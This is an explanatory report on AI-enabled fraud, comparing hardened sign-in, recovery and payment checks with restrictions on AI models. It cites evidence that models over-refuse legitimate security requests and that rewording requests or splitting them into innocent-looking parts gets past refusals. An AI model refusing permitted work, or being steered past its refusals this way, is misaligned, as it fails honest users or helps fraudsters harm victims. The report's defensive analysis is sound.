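# Stopping AI-enabled fraud: hardening sign-in, account recovery and payments compared with restricting AI models

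## Two places to stop AI-enabled fraud

AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which a criminal uses an AI system to do part of the work, such as writing messages, imitating a voice or keeping up a conversation with the victim for days. The crimes are mostly old ones, and AI mainly makes convincing lies easier to produce. Defenders can limit what AI systems will do and who may use them, or they can change the systems a criminal must get past to reach the money, such as a bank's sign-in page and payment checks.

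### A message from the bank

For example, a customer receives a text message that seems to come from her bank, reporting a suspicious payment and giving a link to cancel it. A language model wrote the text in the bank's usual tone, without spelling mistakes. The link opens a copy of the bank's sign-in page, where she types her username, her password and the one-time code that has just arrived on her phone. The criminal enters these details on the real site, changes the password to lock her out, and wires her balance to an account he controls.

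The customer is invented, but her losses follow the pattern described in *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025), a public alert from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation. Many of the receiving accounts are linked to cryptocurrency wallets, according to the alert, so the money moves on quickly and is hard to trace. The alert does not mention AI, and the fraud works without it, since a person can write the same text. Criminals also use the trick in Ireland. Healy's *AIB warning over surge in new fraud cases* (2026) reports that the Irish bank AIB was warning of a surge in August 2026, in which criminals asked customers for security codes on the pretext of cancelling fraudulent transactions.

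Either the company running the AI model or the customer's bank could have stopped the theft. The company could have trained the model to decline the criminal's request for the message, screened the request with a filter, or closed the criminal's account. The bank could have had the customer sign in with a passkey, a cryptographic key pair that replaces the password and works only on the site for which she created it. The copied page would then have collected nothing useful, provided the bank had also disabled her password. Without a passkey, the bank could still have held a large transfer to an unfamiliar account, made minutes after a password change, until it had checked with her through another channel.

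The AI company would see a request for a short, polite text about a suspicious payment, which a real bank might also want, while the bank would see an unfamiliar device, a password reset and a large transfer in quick succession.

### Stolen access and willing payment

The text message was phishing, which means using email, text messages, websites or phone calls to trick someone into giving an impostor credentials or access. Phishing in a phone call, with a live or synthetic voice, is called voice phishing. The customer then suffered an account takeover, a fraud in which the attacker gains control of the victim's account.

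Japan's Financial Services Agency (2025) counted 6,380 hijacked brokerage accounts and 3,505 unauthorised transactions between January and April 2025, with sales of about 161.2 billion yen and purchases of about 143.7 billion yen. The attackers had collected customers' details through phishing sites that posed as real securities companies, according to The Record's *Japan warns of hundreds of millions of dollars in unauthorized trades*. They used the hijacked accounts to push up the price of a stock and sold the same stock from other accounts they controlled, as the rating agency Moody's explained in Investment Executive's *Japan's brokerage hacks highlight risks*. A bank or broker that watches only outgoing transfers would miss this, because the attackers did not need to withdraw anything from the hijacked accounts.

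In an authorised payment scam, by contrast, the victim signs in properly and sends the money personally because of a lie. Fideuram, an Italian private bank, reportedly transferred $108 million after criminals used a cloned voice and a fake WhatsApp identity, and about €36 million remained unrecovered (International Business Times UK, *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice*, 2026). The bank's chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer, according to Fadilpašić's *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (2026). Bank customers can hardly be expected to detect such scams more reliably than a bank.

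Boston Consulting Group's *How Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams* (2026) makes the same distinction in different terms, using "scams" for payments that the customer authorises and "fraud" for deception that gets the criminal into the account. Ordinary usage and most crime statistics count both as fraud.

The distinction matters because a defence that works well against one kind of fraud may do nothing against the other. A passkey would have protected the customer with the fake sign-in page, but not Fideuram, which sent the money itself. Victims lose most of the money through payments they make willingly. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, attributes $359.7 million of reported losses in 2025 to account takeover. Reported losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, in which victims send money to fake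 trading platforms after weeks of friendly persuasion, were $7.2 billion, about twenty times as much.

### Hardening, and how it differs from training

Hardening means changing the systems people use (sign-in, recovery, payments) so that a deceived person or a skilled impostor can do less damage. In response to the brokerage hijackings, for example, Japan's Financial Services Agency amended its supervisory guidelines on 15 October 2025 to make phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication mandatory at securities firms. Multi-factor authentication requires more than one kind of proof to sign in, and it is phishing-resistant if a criminal cannot capture the proof on a fake site and reuse it on the real one. The one-time code in the opening case made sign-in multi-factor but not phishing-resistant.

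Some hardening works by deliberately adding friction, meaning extra time, effort or checks, to risky actions. For example, a bank might hold the first payment to a new recipient overnight, or phone the customer before releasing a large sum. Because most payments are legitimate, these measures mostly delay honest customers.

Hardening is easy to confuse with training people to spot lies, because the two often appear in the same list of advice. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), for example, suggests two defences against targeted phishing: anti-phishing courses for staff, and a rule that only a few employees can open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval. The rule is a form of hardening because it limits the damage even if an employee believes the email, whereas the course relies on the employee becoming suspicious.

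That difference grows as scams become more convincing. Bank scams are now nearly impossible to detect on instinct alone, according to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), a consumer guide to spotting them. In its alert, the FBI still tells people to check web addresses and spelling carefully, but a competent language model makes no spelling mistakes. The alert's advice to hang up and call the bank on a number they have looked up themselves holds up better, because customers who always do this do not have to judge whether the caller sounds genuine. But they must remember to do it every time, under pressure. The check counts as hardening only when the bank builds it into its own procedure, so that the payment cannot go through without it.

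### Restricting the models

Model-side restriction covers any limit on an AI model or on access to it. The best-known kind is refusal, in which the model declines a request it classifies as harmful, such as one for a text message that will get bank customers to hand over their codes. A filter is separate software that screens the model's inputs or outputs. Developers can also ban accounts, for instance after finding that one customer has generated thousands of messages in the names of different banks. And they can choose not to release a model at all, such as a voice-cloning tool that needs only a few seconds of someone's speech.

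All of these depend on the developer keeping control of the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that training produced) and run or alter the model without the developer's supervision. A fraudster running a copy on a rented computer has no account for the developer to ban, and Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams can strip out trained safeguards cheaply. Developers can also lose control of a model unintentionally. In 2023, Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and within a week someone had leaked it online.

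A Spanish case illustrates how much of a fraud business these limits can affect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Spain Arrests Alleged Leader of GXC Team Cybercrime Network* reports that the Guardia Civil arrested a 25-year-old Brazilian accused of leading the "GXC Team", a group that sold fraud tools to other criminals. Investigators blame the group for millions of euros in losses. According to the security firm Group-IB, its products included ready-made phishing sites that imitated 36 Spanish banks and 30 international institutions, at $150 to $900 each; Android malware that intercepted one-time passwords; and an AI system that could generate convincing scam calls in real time.

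Restrictions on models might have prevented the calls or made them less convincing. The fake sites and the malware would have kept working, because neither needs a model once it has been built. Banks could have disrupted more of the fraud by no longer accepting one-time passwords, which would have made intercepted ones useless, but this would not have stopped the calls from persuading people to send money.

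### What a comparison has to measure

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's outputs, because a model cannot distinguish a phishing email it is writing from any other email. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe's reply, argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model, and that blanket statements excluding either layer are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that work on the models has its uses, so the disagreement is over how much effort to put into each layer. Settling it takes three kinds of evidence.

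The first is how much protection a defence gives now, measured by how much fraud fails or how much money is not stolen. Developers can count refusals and banks can count customers with passkeys, but neither count measures how many thefts failed, because some attackers will have moved to another model, route or victim (displacement).

Crime statistics do not fill the gap. The FBI's November 2025 alert reported more than 5,100 account takeover complaints and $262 million in losses since January, while its annual report gives about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million for the whole year. The full-year count should not be lower than the count for the first eleven months, so the FBI must have counted differently for the annual report, and both sets of figures are best treated as rough.

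The figures for AI are even less reliable. The annual report labels 22,364 complaints as involving AI, with losses of $893 million, or roughly 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Those shares reflect what victims noticed or suspected. Only 803 of the 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing carry the label, which is unsurprising because the recipient of a well-written message cannot tell whether AI wrote it. The FBI says many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. AI's true share of fraud could therefore be several times the reported one, and these totals cannot show how much fraud would disappear if every model refused to help.

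A defence's durability is how much of its protection remains as AI becomes more capable and more widely available. In Japan, the language was a defence that nobody designed. Few foreigners can write natural Japanese, and according to *Securities Trading Accounts Compromised; Further Attacks Expected*, an article on Nippon.com, that difficulty had long been the greatest defence against overseas hackers. Generative AI and other new tools then made it possible to produce fake emails and websites good enough to amaze even the brokerages. A defence that depends on attackers writing badly therefore has very low durability. A sign-in method that works only on the genuine site should be more durable, because better writing in a fake email does not change which site the customer is on.

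Other cases are harder to judge. An overnight hold on a payment applies whether a person or an AI wrote the scam message, but a chatbot that can talk to the victim all night might keep them deceived until morning. A model's refusal to help protects people only while criminals lack an equally good model that will not refuse. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, that is a reason not to rely on refusals for long.

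Tighter security also burdens honest users. Brokerage customers in Japan wanted simple sign-in and quick orders, and when the firms added security requirements, customers struggling with them overwhelmed the call centres. Moody's lists inconvenience to users among the reasons multi-factor authentication is still not universal, even though it has proved very effective against this kind of attack. Fraud statistics do not include the losses of customers who give up or cannot get into an account on the day a bill falls due.

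Refusals also burden honest users. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat requests from people defending computer systems, a safety-focused model refused one in five legitimate requests. Across the study, models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authorisation, against 11.6% of those that did not. Rewording the first group to leave out the claim of authorisation lowered the refusal rate on the same tasks to 13.7%, a workaround that both honest users and fraudsters can find by trial and error. Security work is an unusually hard case because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary, and someone drafting a payment reminder for a small business should meet far fewer refusals.

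## Breaking a fraud into steps to see what each defence can reach

Writing out a fraud step by step before choosing a defence helps show where each defence would act and which defences guard a step the criminal can skip.

### Eight steps

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) divides fraud into six stages, based on UK fraud law and past incidents, to find where a criminal might ask a language model for help. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

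- **Planning**: choosing the type of attack and the victims, and gathering the tools.
- **Reconnaissance**: collecting information about the target, who may be one person or a group.
- **Falsification**: impersonating someone the victim trusts, or faking a website, profile or document.
- **Engagement**: making contact, building rapport and deceiving the victim into giving up information or money.
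- **Evasion**: changing tactics to avoid detection, for example after working out what triggers a bank's alerts.
- **Scaling**: reaching more victims, for example through several channels at once.

Comparing defences requires splitting the end of the engagement stage into two steps, gaining access to the account and moving money out of it. Both happen inside systems that a bank or an employer runs and can change. The eight steps need not happen in this order, because evasion and scaling go on throughout and some frauds don't require access to an account.

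### Three frauds traced through the steps

In an account takeover by phishing, like the one that began with a text message from "the bank", AI mostly helps with the early steps. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, point out that a language model can write thousands of different emails that all do the same job, at almost no cost. Many filters recognise text from known scams, so they miss newly worded messages. Models also translate fluently, which removes the language barrier that used to protect Japan's brokerage customers. But the criminal still has to enter the stolen password and code on the real site and get a transfer past the bank's checks, and better writing doesn't help with either step.

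Suppose a criminal wants to redirect a company's salaries by impersonating an employee to its IT help desk. He finds the names of a payroll clerk and her manager, and clones the clerk's voice from a recording of a talk she gave. Late on a Friday he phones the help desk as the clerk, says that her phone is lost, and asks for a new password and permission to register a new device. If the help-desk agent agrees, he signs in as the clerk and changes the account numbers for the salaries. AI makes the research and voice cloning easier, and a voice-cloning company could refuse to clone the voice of anyone who has not consented. But the criminal still needs the agent's approval, and the company he is targeting sets the rules for giving it.

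According to the FBI, criminals running a cryptocurrency investment scam make contact through a text message, an advert or a dating app and soon move the conversation to a messaging service. They introduce the victim to a group of supposed experts and then to a fake trading platform that displays invented profits. They may offer loans so the victim can invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the criminals demand taxes and fees. A romance scam follows a similar course, with a supposed emergency in place of the investment.

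Most of the work in such a scam is conversation. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of these scams with the forced labour of trafficked people. Heiding and Lermen argue that language models can now keep up a believable dialogue for days or weeks, so AI probably saves criminals more work here than in the other two frauds. Model refusals can stop little of this, because most of the messages, such as a question about the victim's day, are harmless in themselves.

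The victim signs in and pays, so the criminal never has to gain access. The payment is the only step the bank controls, but the bank usually gets several chances to stop the fraud. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, compiles members' figures and shows that romance scams in 2025 averaged nearly ten payments per case and investment scams nearly four.

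The table compares the three frauds. **A** marks a step that AI makes easier. **R** marks a step where the request itself would give a model reason to refuse, and **R?** marks one where the request would often look innocent. **H** marks a step that passes through a sign-in, recovery or payment system that its owner can harden.

| Step | Account takeover by phishing | Impersonating an employee to a help desk | Investment or romance scam |
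|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choose a bank to imitate (A, R?) | Choose a company and an employee (A, R?) | Choose a story and a type of victim (A, R?) |
| Reconnaissance | Find out who banks there (A, R?) | Find names, job details and a voice recording (A, R?) | Read profiles for signs of loneliness or savings (A, R?) |
| Falsification | Write the message and copy the sign-in page (A, R) | Clone the voice (A, R) | Invent a person and a trading platform (A, R?) |
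| Engagement | Send the message, perhaps follow up by phone (A, R?) | Call the help desk (A, R?) | Chat for weeks (A, R?) |
| Gaining access | Use the password and code on the real site (H) | Get a password reset and a new device registered (H) | Not needed |
| Moving money | Transfer the balance (H) | Change the salary account numbers (H) | Persuade the victim to pay, often repeatedly (H) |
| Evasion | Reword messages, keep transfers below alert levels (A, R?, H) | Try again with another agent (A, H) | Coach the victim on what to tell the bank (A, R, H) |
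| Scaling | Send unique messages to thousands (A, R?) | Repeat at other companies (A, R?) | Run many conversations at once (A, R?) |

AI helps criminals mainly with the preparation and the talking, and refusals act mainly on those same steps. Hardening acts on the steps where the criminal needs a system to do something. There are many question marks for refusals because a criminal can divide a suspicious request into ordinary-looking ones. Mai and colleagues found that models helped more when requests were split this way than when the criminal purpose was explicit. Account bans are more likely to work at the scaling step, where the number of requests looks suspicious even if each one looks innocent.

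The table leaves out social media companies and phone networks, which could interrupt the engagement step. In the first half of 2026, 58% of authorised payment scam cases in Britain started on online platforms and another 16% on telecoms networks, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). UK Finance reports that when banks shared intelligence with one large platform, detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30%. Banks have an interest in shifting responsibility to the platforms, but blocking a scam advert before it appears does prevent the later steps that depend on it.

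### The perfect-imitation test

The map shows where a control acts but not how long it will stay effective. One way to judge this is to ask whether the control would still work if the message or voice were a perfect imitation, such as a text in exactly the bank's wording or a call in which a mother cannot tell the voice from her son's. Any control that relies on someone noticing the fake would fail this test.

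A spam warning based on a message's wording is unreliable because, as Heiding and Lermen note, malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form. One email in their study of 108 older volunteers invited recipients to a charity event with free coffee and did not mention passwords or bank accounts. Criminals can also test drafts on the same models that defenders use for detection until one gets through. A warning based on the sender works better, because even a perfect copy of a bank's wording does not come from the bank's servers. Heiding and Lermen therefore favour cryptographic proof of who sent a message, though this offers little protection against a stranger using a name the victim doesn't know.

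A **texted code** also fails, because the real customer receives it and can be talked into giving it away. UK Finance reports that criminals routinely obtain codes this way and use them to approve purchases or add the victim's card to a digital wallet. Codes make each theft take more work, but AI reduces that work. UK Finance still credits codes, with related checks, for lowering the average loss in frauds that use stolen card details remotely, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But the number of cases more than doubled over the same period, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, and total losses barely fell, from £432.3 million to £423.5 million.

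A **passkey** passes the test, because even a perfect copy of the bank's site cannot use it. But the criminal in the help-desk example gets around the clerk's passkey by persuading an agent to let him register a new device. The test therefore has to cover every way into an account, including each fallback (any other way in that remains open, such as a password or a texted code) and account recovery, the procedure for customers who have lost their credentials.

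A payment delay is only a partial defence, because it prevents a loss only if someone uses the time to discover the truth. A fake emergency call relies on urgency, so a one-night delay may be enough to expose it. But someone who has trusted a fake online partner for three months may still confirm the payment the next morning.

Some controls that work well now would fail against better voice cloning. UK Finance describes voice recognition as an effective tool in telephone banking, where fraud losses fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record, partly because customers used telephone banking less. A perfect copy of a customer's voice would defeat the check, so a bank that relies on it should already be preparing a replacement.

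A control can also pass the test but miss a whole class of fraud. Confirmation of payee, a check used by British banks, compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. If a criminal poses as the customer's solicitor and supplies new account details, the names will usually not match, however good the imitation. But an investment scam victim who means to pay the fake company may enter its name correctly and see a match. UK Finance observes that people who believe in the payee tend to proceed despite warnings. The test therefore works best alongside the map, which shows whether the fraud includes the step that the control protects.

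Controls that do not depend on the victim's judgement are worth having, as the experience of one of Heiding and Lermen's volunteers illustrates. The volunteer, a retired physician aged 85 who had clicked on a link in one of their test emails, told them that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

### How much of the loss better sign-in could prevent

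Passkeys do well on the test, so how much fraud they can prevent depends largely on how much of it involves a stolen sign-in. The figures support only a rough estimate of that share, but they do put limits on it.

The FBI's complaint centre recorded $20.9 billion of losses in 2025, up 26% on the year before. The bureau classed less than 2% of this as account takeover, but better sign-in could prevent a larger share because stolen access plays a part in other crimes. One is business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a hijacked or imitated business email account to misdirect a payment. It cost $3.0 billion, but the FBI does not separate the hijacked accounts from the imitated ones.

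A generous upper limit for losses that began with a stolen sign-in is about $5.1 billion, or a quarter of all losses. This includes account takeover and assumes that every dollar lost to business email compromise, personal data breaches, identity theft, phishing and SIM swapping (hijacking a phone number) also began that way. Investment, tech support, romance and government impersonation scams cost $12.5 billion, about 60%, and in most of these the victims send the money themselves.

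British figures divide more cleanly because banks record whether the customer authorised each payment. UK Finance reports £703.4 million of unauthorised losses in 2025 and £576.4 million of authorised ones. Account takeover accounts for a minority of the unauthorised losses. Criminals stole £104.4 million by getting into online, phone or mobile banking and £37.8 million by taking over card accounts, together 11% of all losses. Most of the other unauthorised losses involved card details or stolen cards. Stronger approval of online card payments could also prevent some of these, particularly where criminals now obtain a texted code, but UK Finance does not give the amount.

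Payments that victims approve also make up a growing share of fraud losses, at 48% now compared with 35% in 2020. In the first half of 2026, losses from these authorised scams rose by 22% to £316 million, while unauthorised losses fell by 2% to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter. Authorised scams are far less common than unauthorised fraud, but the average loss is much larger, at about £2,300 per case compared with £210.

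Impersonation scams, in which the criminal poses as someone the victim already meant to pay, or as the bank or police, have been shrinking, from over half of authorised scam losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. UK Finance, the banks' own association, credits the fall in impersonation to banks' investment in prevention and customer education. It is hardly neutral, but the fall does suggest that better imitation need not mean higher losses when payments pass through good checks. Criminals may also have switched to scams that these checks miss (displacement), but annual totals cannot show whether the same criminals switched.

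In the United States, by contrast, reports of high-loss impersonation scams from people aged 60 and over more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, according to data from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency (cited by Heiding and Lermen). These are numbers of reports, not amounts lost, so they are not directly comparable with the British figures.

PYMNTS's *Scams Capture 22.4% of Fraud Dollars as Banks Adjust Defenses* (2026) gives scams less than half the share of fraud losses they have in Britain. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reports over 220,000 cases in Britain's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for the period, and attributes the increase to account takeover and identity fraud. Ranking defences by case numbers would therefore give sign-in a higher priority than ranking them by money lost.

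Banks also told Open Banking (2026), which monitors fraud in payments made through Britain's open banking system, that newer scams are increasingly hard to classify as either authorised or unauthorised fraud. A criminal might talk a customer into approving a new device and then make the transfers himself. Better sign-in may therefore prevent some losses that appear in the statistics as scams, but the classification would have to be very wrong for it to prevent most losses by value.

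### How much fraud uses AI

Nobody knows well what share of fraud losses involves AI. Complaints that the FBI labels as AI-related account for about 4% of reported losses overall, but about 7% for investment scams, 2% for romance scams and 1% for business email compromise. Investment scams make up $632 million of the $893 million in losses from AI-related complaints. The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so the figures do not yet show a trend.

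The FBI's figures for AI-related fraud losses are probably too low, because victims can report AI use only when they notice it. The FBI infers this from the gap between the $632 million in investment losses labelled as AI-related and total investment losses of over $8 billion. The inference is plausible but unproven, since the same gap would appear if criminals had carried out most of these scams without AI. The label may also cover some complaints that didn't involve criminals using AI, such as those where the fake investment was an "AI trading" product.

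Records from investigations are not much better, as Mai and colleagues found that incident reports rarely record which AI models criminals used or how existing defences performed. Without knowing the model, nobody can tell whether the criminal got past its refusals, used a model with no safeguards, or asked for something so ordinary that no model would have refused.

Even if we knew exactly what share of fraud is AI-enabled, we would not know how much fraud a perfect restriction on models would prevent. Reuters, which worked with Heiding and Lermen, documented people held in Southeast Asian scam compounds and forced to use language models on their targets. Those frauds would count as AI-enabled, but without the models the workers could still write the messages themselves, more slowly and in fewer languages.

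## Sign-in that cannot be phished

Better sign-in can prevent only fraud that relies on stolen access. Passkeys protect against this kind of fraud even when the customer hasn't noticed anything wrong.

### How a passkey works

A password is a secret the customer shares with the site, so she can also give it to the wrong person. A passkey replaces the password with a private key, which creates digital signatures, and a linked public key, which can only check them. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) describes how sites register a passkey and later use it for sign-in.

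When a customer creates a passkey for her bank:

1. The bank's site sends her browser a random value, called a challenge, and the domain name to which the passkey will belong.
2. Her phone, computer or security key (the authenticator) generates a new key pair for that domain and stores the private key.
3. The authenticator returns the public key, which the bank saves with her account.

When she signs in:

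1. The site sends a new challenge.
2. Her browser passes the challenge to the authenticator, together with the domain of the page she is actually on.
3. The authenticator looks for a passkey for that domain, and she approves its use with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN.
4. The authenticator signs the challenge and the site's address with the private key.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and address are the right ones.

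The signature is Sign(*k*, *A* ‖ H(*C*)), where *k* is the private key, H is a hash function (which turns data into a short fingerprint) and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. *C* contains the challenge and the page's address. *A* contains a hash of the domain, a counter, and a flag recording whether the user unlocked the authenticator.

The challenge is new each time, so a criminal who records a signature cannot reuse it. The signature also covers the site's address, so it will not work on another site. Stealing the bank's database would give the criminal only public keys, which cannot sign anything.

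Bhardwaj and Sastry give the example of a fake domain that spells "google" with two zeros. A hurried reader may miss the difference, but the authenticator has no passkey for that domain, so it signs nothing.

### A relay attack on a code and on a passkey

In the opening example, a criminal copied a customer's texted code from a fake bank page to the real one. Criminals can automate this. Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues (2021), in *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?*, describe such relay attacks, which work like this against a password and a texted code:

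1. The customer types her username and password into the copied page.
2. The criminal's software enters them on the bank's real site within seconds.
3. The bank accepts the password and texts her a code.
4. The copied page asks for the code. She is expecting this, because the real site always asks for one.
5. She types it in, the software forwards it before it expires, and the bank signs the criminal in.

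Ready-made tools such as Evilginx make the attack easy to run against many people. An app code is no safer against phishing than a texted one, because the customer can type either into a phishing page.

If the account accepts only a passkey, the same attack fails:

1. The customer opens the copied page and chooses to sign in.
2. The criminal's software starts a sign-in on the real site, receives a genuine challenge and forwards it to the copied page.
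3. Her browser passes on the challenge with the copied page's domain. The authenticator finds no passkey for that domain and returns nothing.

Some older security keys would still produce a signature, but it would cover the copied page's domain, so the bank would reject it. The criminal's best remaining option is to ask for something else, such as a texted code if the bank still accepts one as a fallback.

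The protection assumes that the browser reports the domain correctly and that the bank checks the signature properly. Both assumptions sometimes fail.

### Synced passkeys, device-bound passkeys and hardware keys

All passkeys resist fake sites in the same way, but they differ in where the private key is kept. A password manager, such as Apple's or Google's, copies a synced passkey between the owner's devices. A device-bound passkey stays in the phone or computer that created it. A hardware key is a small separate device that holds its own passkeys and connects by USB or short-range radio.

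*Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (Büttner and Gruschka, 2025) compares these options on security, ease of use and cost. The table draws mainly on that comparison.

| | Synced passkey | Device-bound passkey | Hardware key |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the private key is kept** | On several devices, through a password manager | In secure hardware inside one phone or computer | In secure hardware on a separate device |
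| **If the owner loses the device** | Another device usually still has the passkey | The owner needs another passkey or account recovery | The owner needs a spare key or account recovery |
| **How someone could steal the private key** | Malware, or a takeover of the password manager account | Very difficult, even with the device in hand | Very difficult, even with the device in hand |
| **Extra cost** | Usually none | None | About $30 to over $100 |

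Syncing passkeys makes it less likely that a lost phone will lock someone out, but it also makes the password manager a valuable target. Büttner and Gruschka cite the 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass as evidence of this risk. They also found that some providers protect all of a user's passkeys with only a master password, so a criminal who phished that password could get them all. Google requires more, such as the screen lock of an Android phone that already has the passkeys.

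Many password managers also let users share passkeys, so a criminal could persuade a victim to share one. The victim cannot reliably undo this, because the criminal may already have copied the key.

Synced passkeys are still the sensible default for bank customers, because they lose phones far more often than they encounter malware built to steal passkeys. A hardware key is worth its cost for staff who can change payroll details or reset other people's accounts.

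### Evidence from real attacks

The best-documented case is an attack on the internet security company Cloudflare in July 2022. According to Cloudflare (2022), in under a minute at least 76 employees received text messages linking to a copy of the company's sign-in page. The attackers had registered the page's domain less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to catch it. The page sent whatever the employees typed straight to the attackers and was built to ask for a one-time code as well.

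Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on the fake page. The attackers tried them on the real sign-in page but could not sign in without the hardware key that the company requires for every application. Cloudflare reset the three passwords 47 minutes after the first messages arrived, which would have been far too late if the attackers had needed only a password and a code.

This is one incident, described by a company that sells sign-in security. But Cloudflare's logs show that sign-in attempts with correct passwords failed at the hardware key check, which is better evidence than an absence of thefts alone. Twilio, a communications company hit by a very similar attack around the same time, was breached. The two companies probably differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

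Cloudflare reports that, like Google, it had seen no successful phishing attacks since giving staff hardware keys. Google also compared how well different sign-in checks prevent account takeover and found hardware keys among the most secure, according to Cloudflare's *The (hard) key to stop phishing* (2022). Neither company's record is a controlled trial, and both companies can require staff to use a key, which a bank cannot easily do with its customers.

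Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, reviewed published attacks on passkeys and added some of their own, including one in which the attacker gets the victim to sign a relayed challenge. They concluded that a successful attack takes substantial effort and resources. This makes such attacks less suited to fraud against ordinary customers, which is profitable mainly because each attempt costs little.

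### What training achieves by comparison

Many organisations instead try to teach staff to recognise phishing. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested such training at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Over eight months, the centre sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, using ten different messages.

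The centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked on a link saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just received.

Employees in the training groups clicked less often, but by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered much more. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about a change in holiday policy. A criminal with a language model can easily try many messages and keep the ones that work, so training would have to improve a great deal to counter this.

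In the first month, 10% of employees clicked, and by the end of the eight months 56% had clicked at least once. Avoiding one email did not reliably predict that someone would avoid the next. The centre's compulsory annual security course did not seem to help either, because employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year before.

Training has a small effect partly because few people read the material. More than half of visits to a training page lasted less than ten seconds. People who completed the interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

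The trial counted clicks, and some people who clicked would have stopped at the sign-in page, so the 56% overstates how many accounts a real attacker would have taken. It is still a poor result for a defence that needs people to be careful every time. At Cloudflare, three people gave away their passwords and the attackers still could not sign in.

Training people to report suspicious messages may be more useful, because a single report can protect everyone else. Cloudflare's employees began reporting the texts within about a minute, and two minutes after the first reports the security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake site.

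### Stolen sessions and infected devices

After a customer signs in, the bank's site gives her browser a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps her signed in. Anyone who copies it can use her account without her passkey until the session ends. A fake site cannot collect the cookie by relaying a passkey sign-in, because the sign-in fails, so the thief usually needs access to her device.

The attackers who targeted Cloudflare had prepared for this. After asking for the code, their phishing page would have started downloading AnyDesk, a legitimate program for controlling a computer remotely. None of the employees reached that step, and Cloudflare says its security software would have blocked the installation.

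Home computers rarely have that protection. A caller posing as the bank could persuade a customer to install the program and then sign in. The passkey would work as designed, but the caller could then use her session. Requiring another passkey signature before a large payment would stop a thief who had only the cookie, but the caller might persuade her to approve that too.

Malware can also attack the passkeys themselves. *Pass the Passkey*, published in August 2026 by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates three attacks on passkeys synced by Google Password Manager in Chrome on Windows. All three start with malware already on the victim's computer, but it does not need administrator rights.

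- **Using the victim's computer to sign in.** The malware uses a key that identifies the computer to Google's cloud service and asks the service to sign a challenge. This needs no fingerprint or PIN, so it works on sites that do not require one. It also worked on some sites that did require one but failed to check the flag. One of them was eBay, which has since fixed the problem.
- **Faking the fingerprint or PIN check.** The attacker makes Chrome register the computer again, then adds a key of his own. Google's service treats signatures from that key as proof that the owner has unlocked the device. He can then sign in from his own computer.
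- **Copying every passkey.** The attacker forces another registration and copies a master key from Chrome's memory. With it he can decrypt all the victim's synced passkeys, including any created later. Unit 42 found that Google's system had no way to replace the master key.

Unit 42 demonstrated these attacks in tests and did not report criminals using them. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkey standard, has argued that no system is immune if the device it runs on is compromised. That is true, but the damage can depend greatly on where the passkeys are stored. An attacker who has copied a victim's synced passkeys still has them after she removes the malware, whereas the malware could not have copied passkeys from a hardware key.

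### Sites that skip the checks

A passkey protects an account only if the site checks the signature properly. Jannett, Mayer and colleagues catalogued 872 websites that accept passkeys and tested 103 of them (*The State of Passkeys*, USENIX Security 2026). They built a tool that alters the messages between browser and site, and used it to try 15 types of attack, ten of which earlier research had not covered.

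They found critical flaws on 18 of the 103 sites. Attackers could use these flaws to take over accounts, delete users' passkeys or lock users out. Fifty-three sites were open to at least one attack rated high-severity.

The analyst firm KuppingerCole reports that five sites in the study did not check the signature at all, which the researchers confirmed by signing in to accounts as the victim. It also reports that 22 sites did not validate the challenge properly. Without that check, an attacker may be able to reuse an old signature.

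Some of the other failures matter less. For example, 57 sites ignored the counter, which is meant to reveal a copied key. Unit 42 notes that synced passkeys commonly send the same counter value every time, so checking it would often fail to detect a copy.

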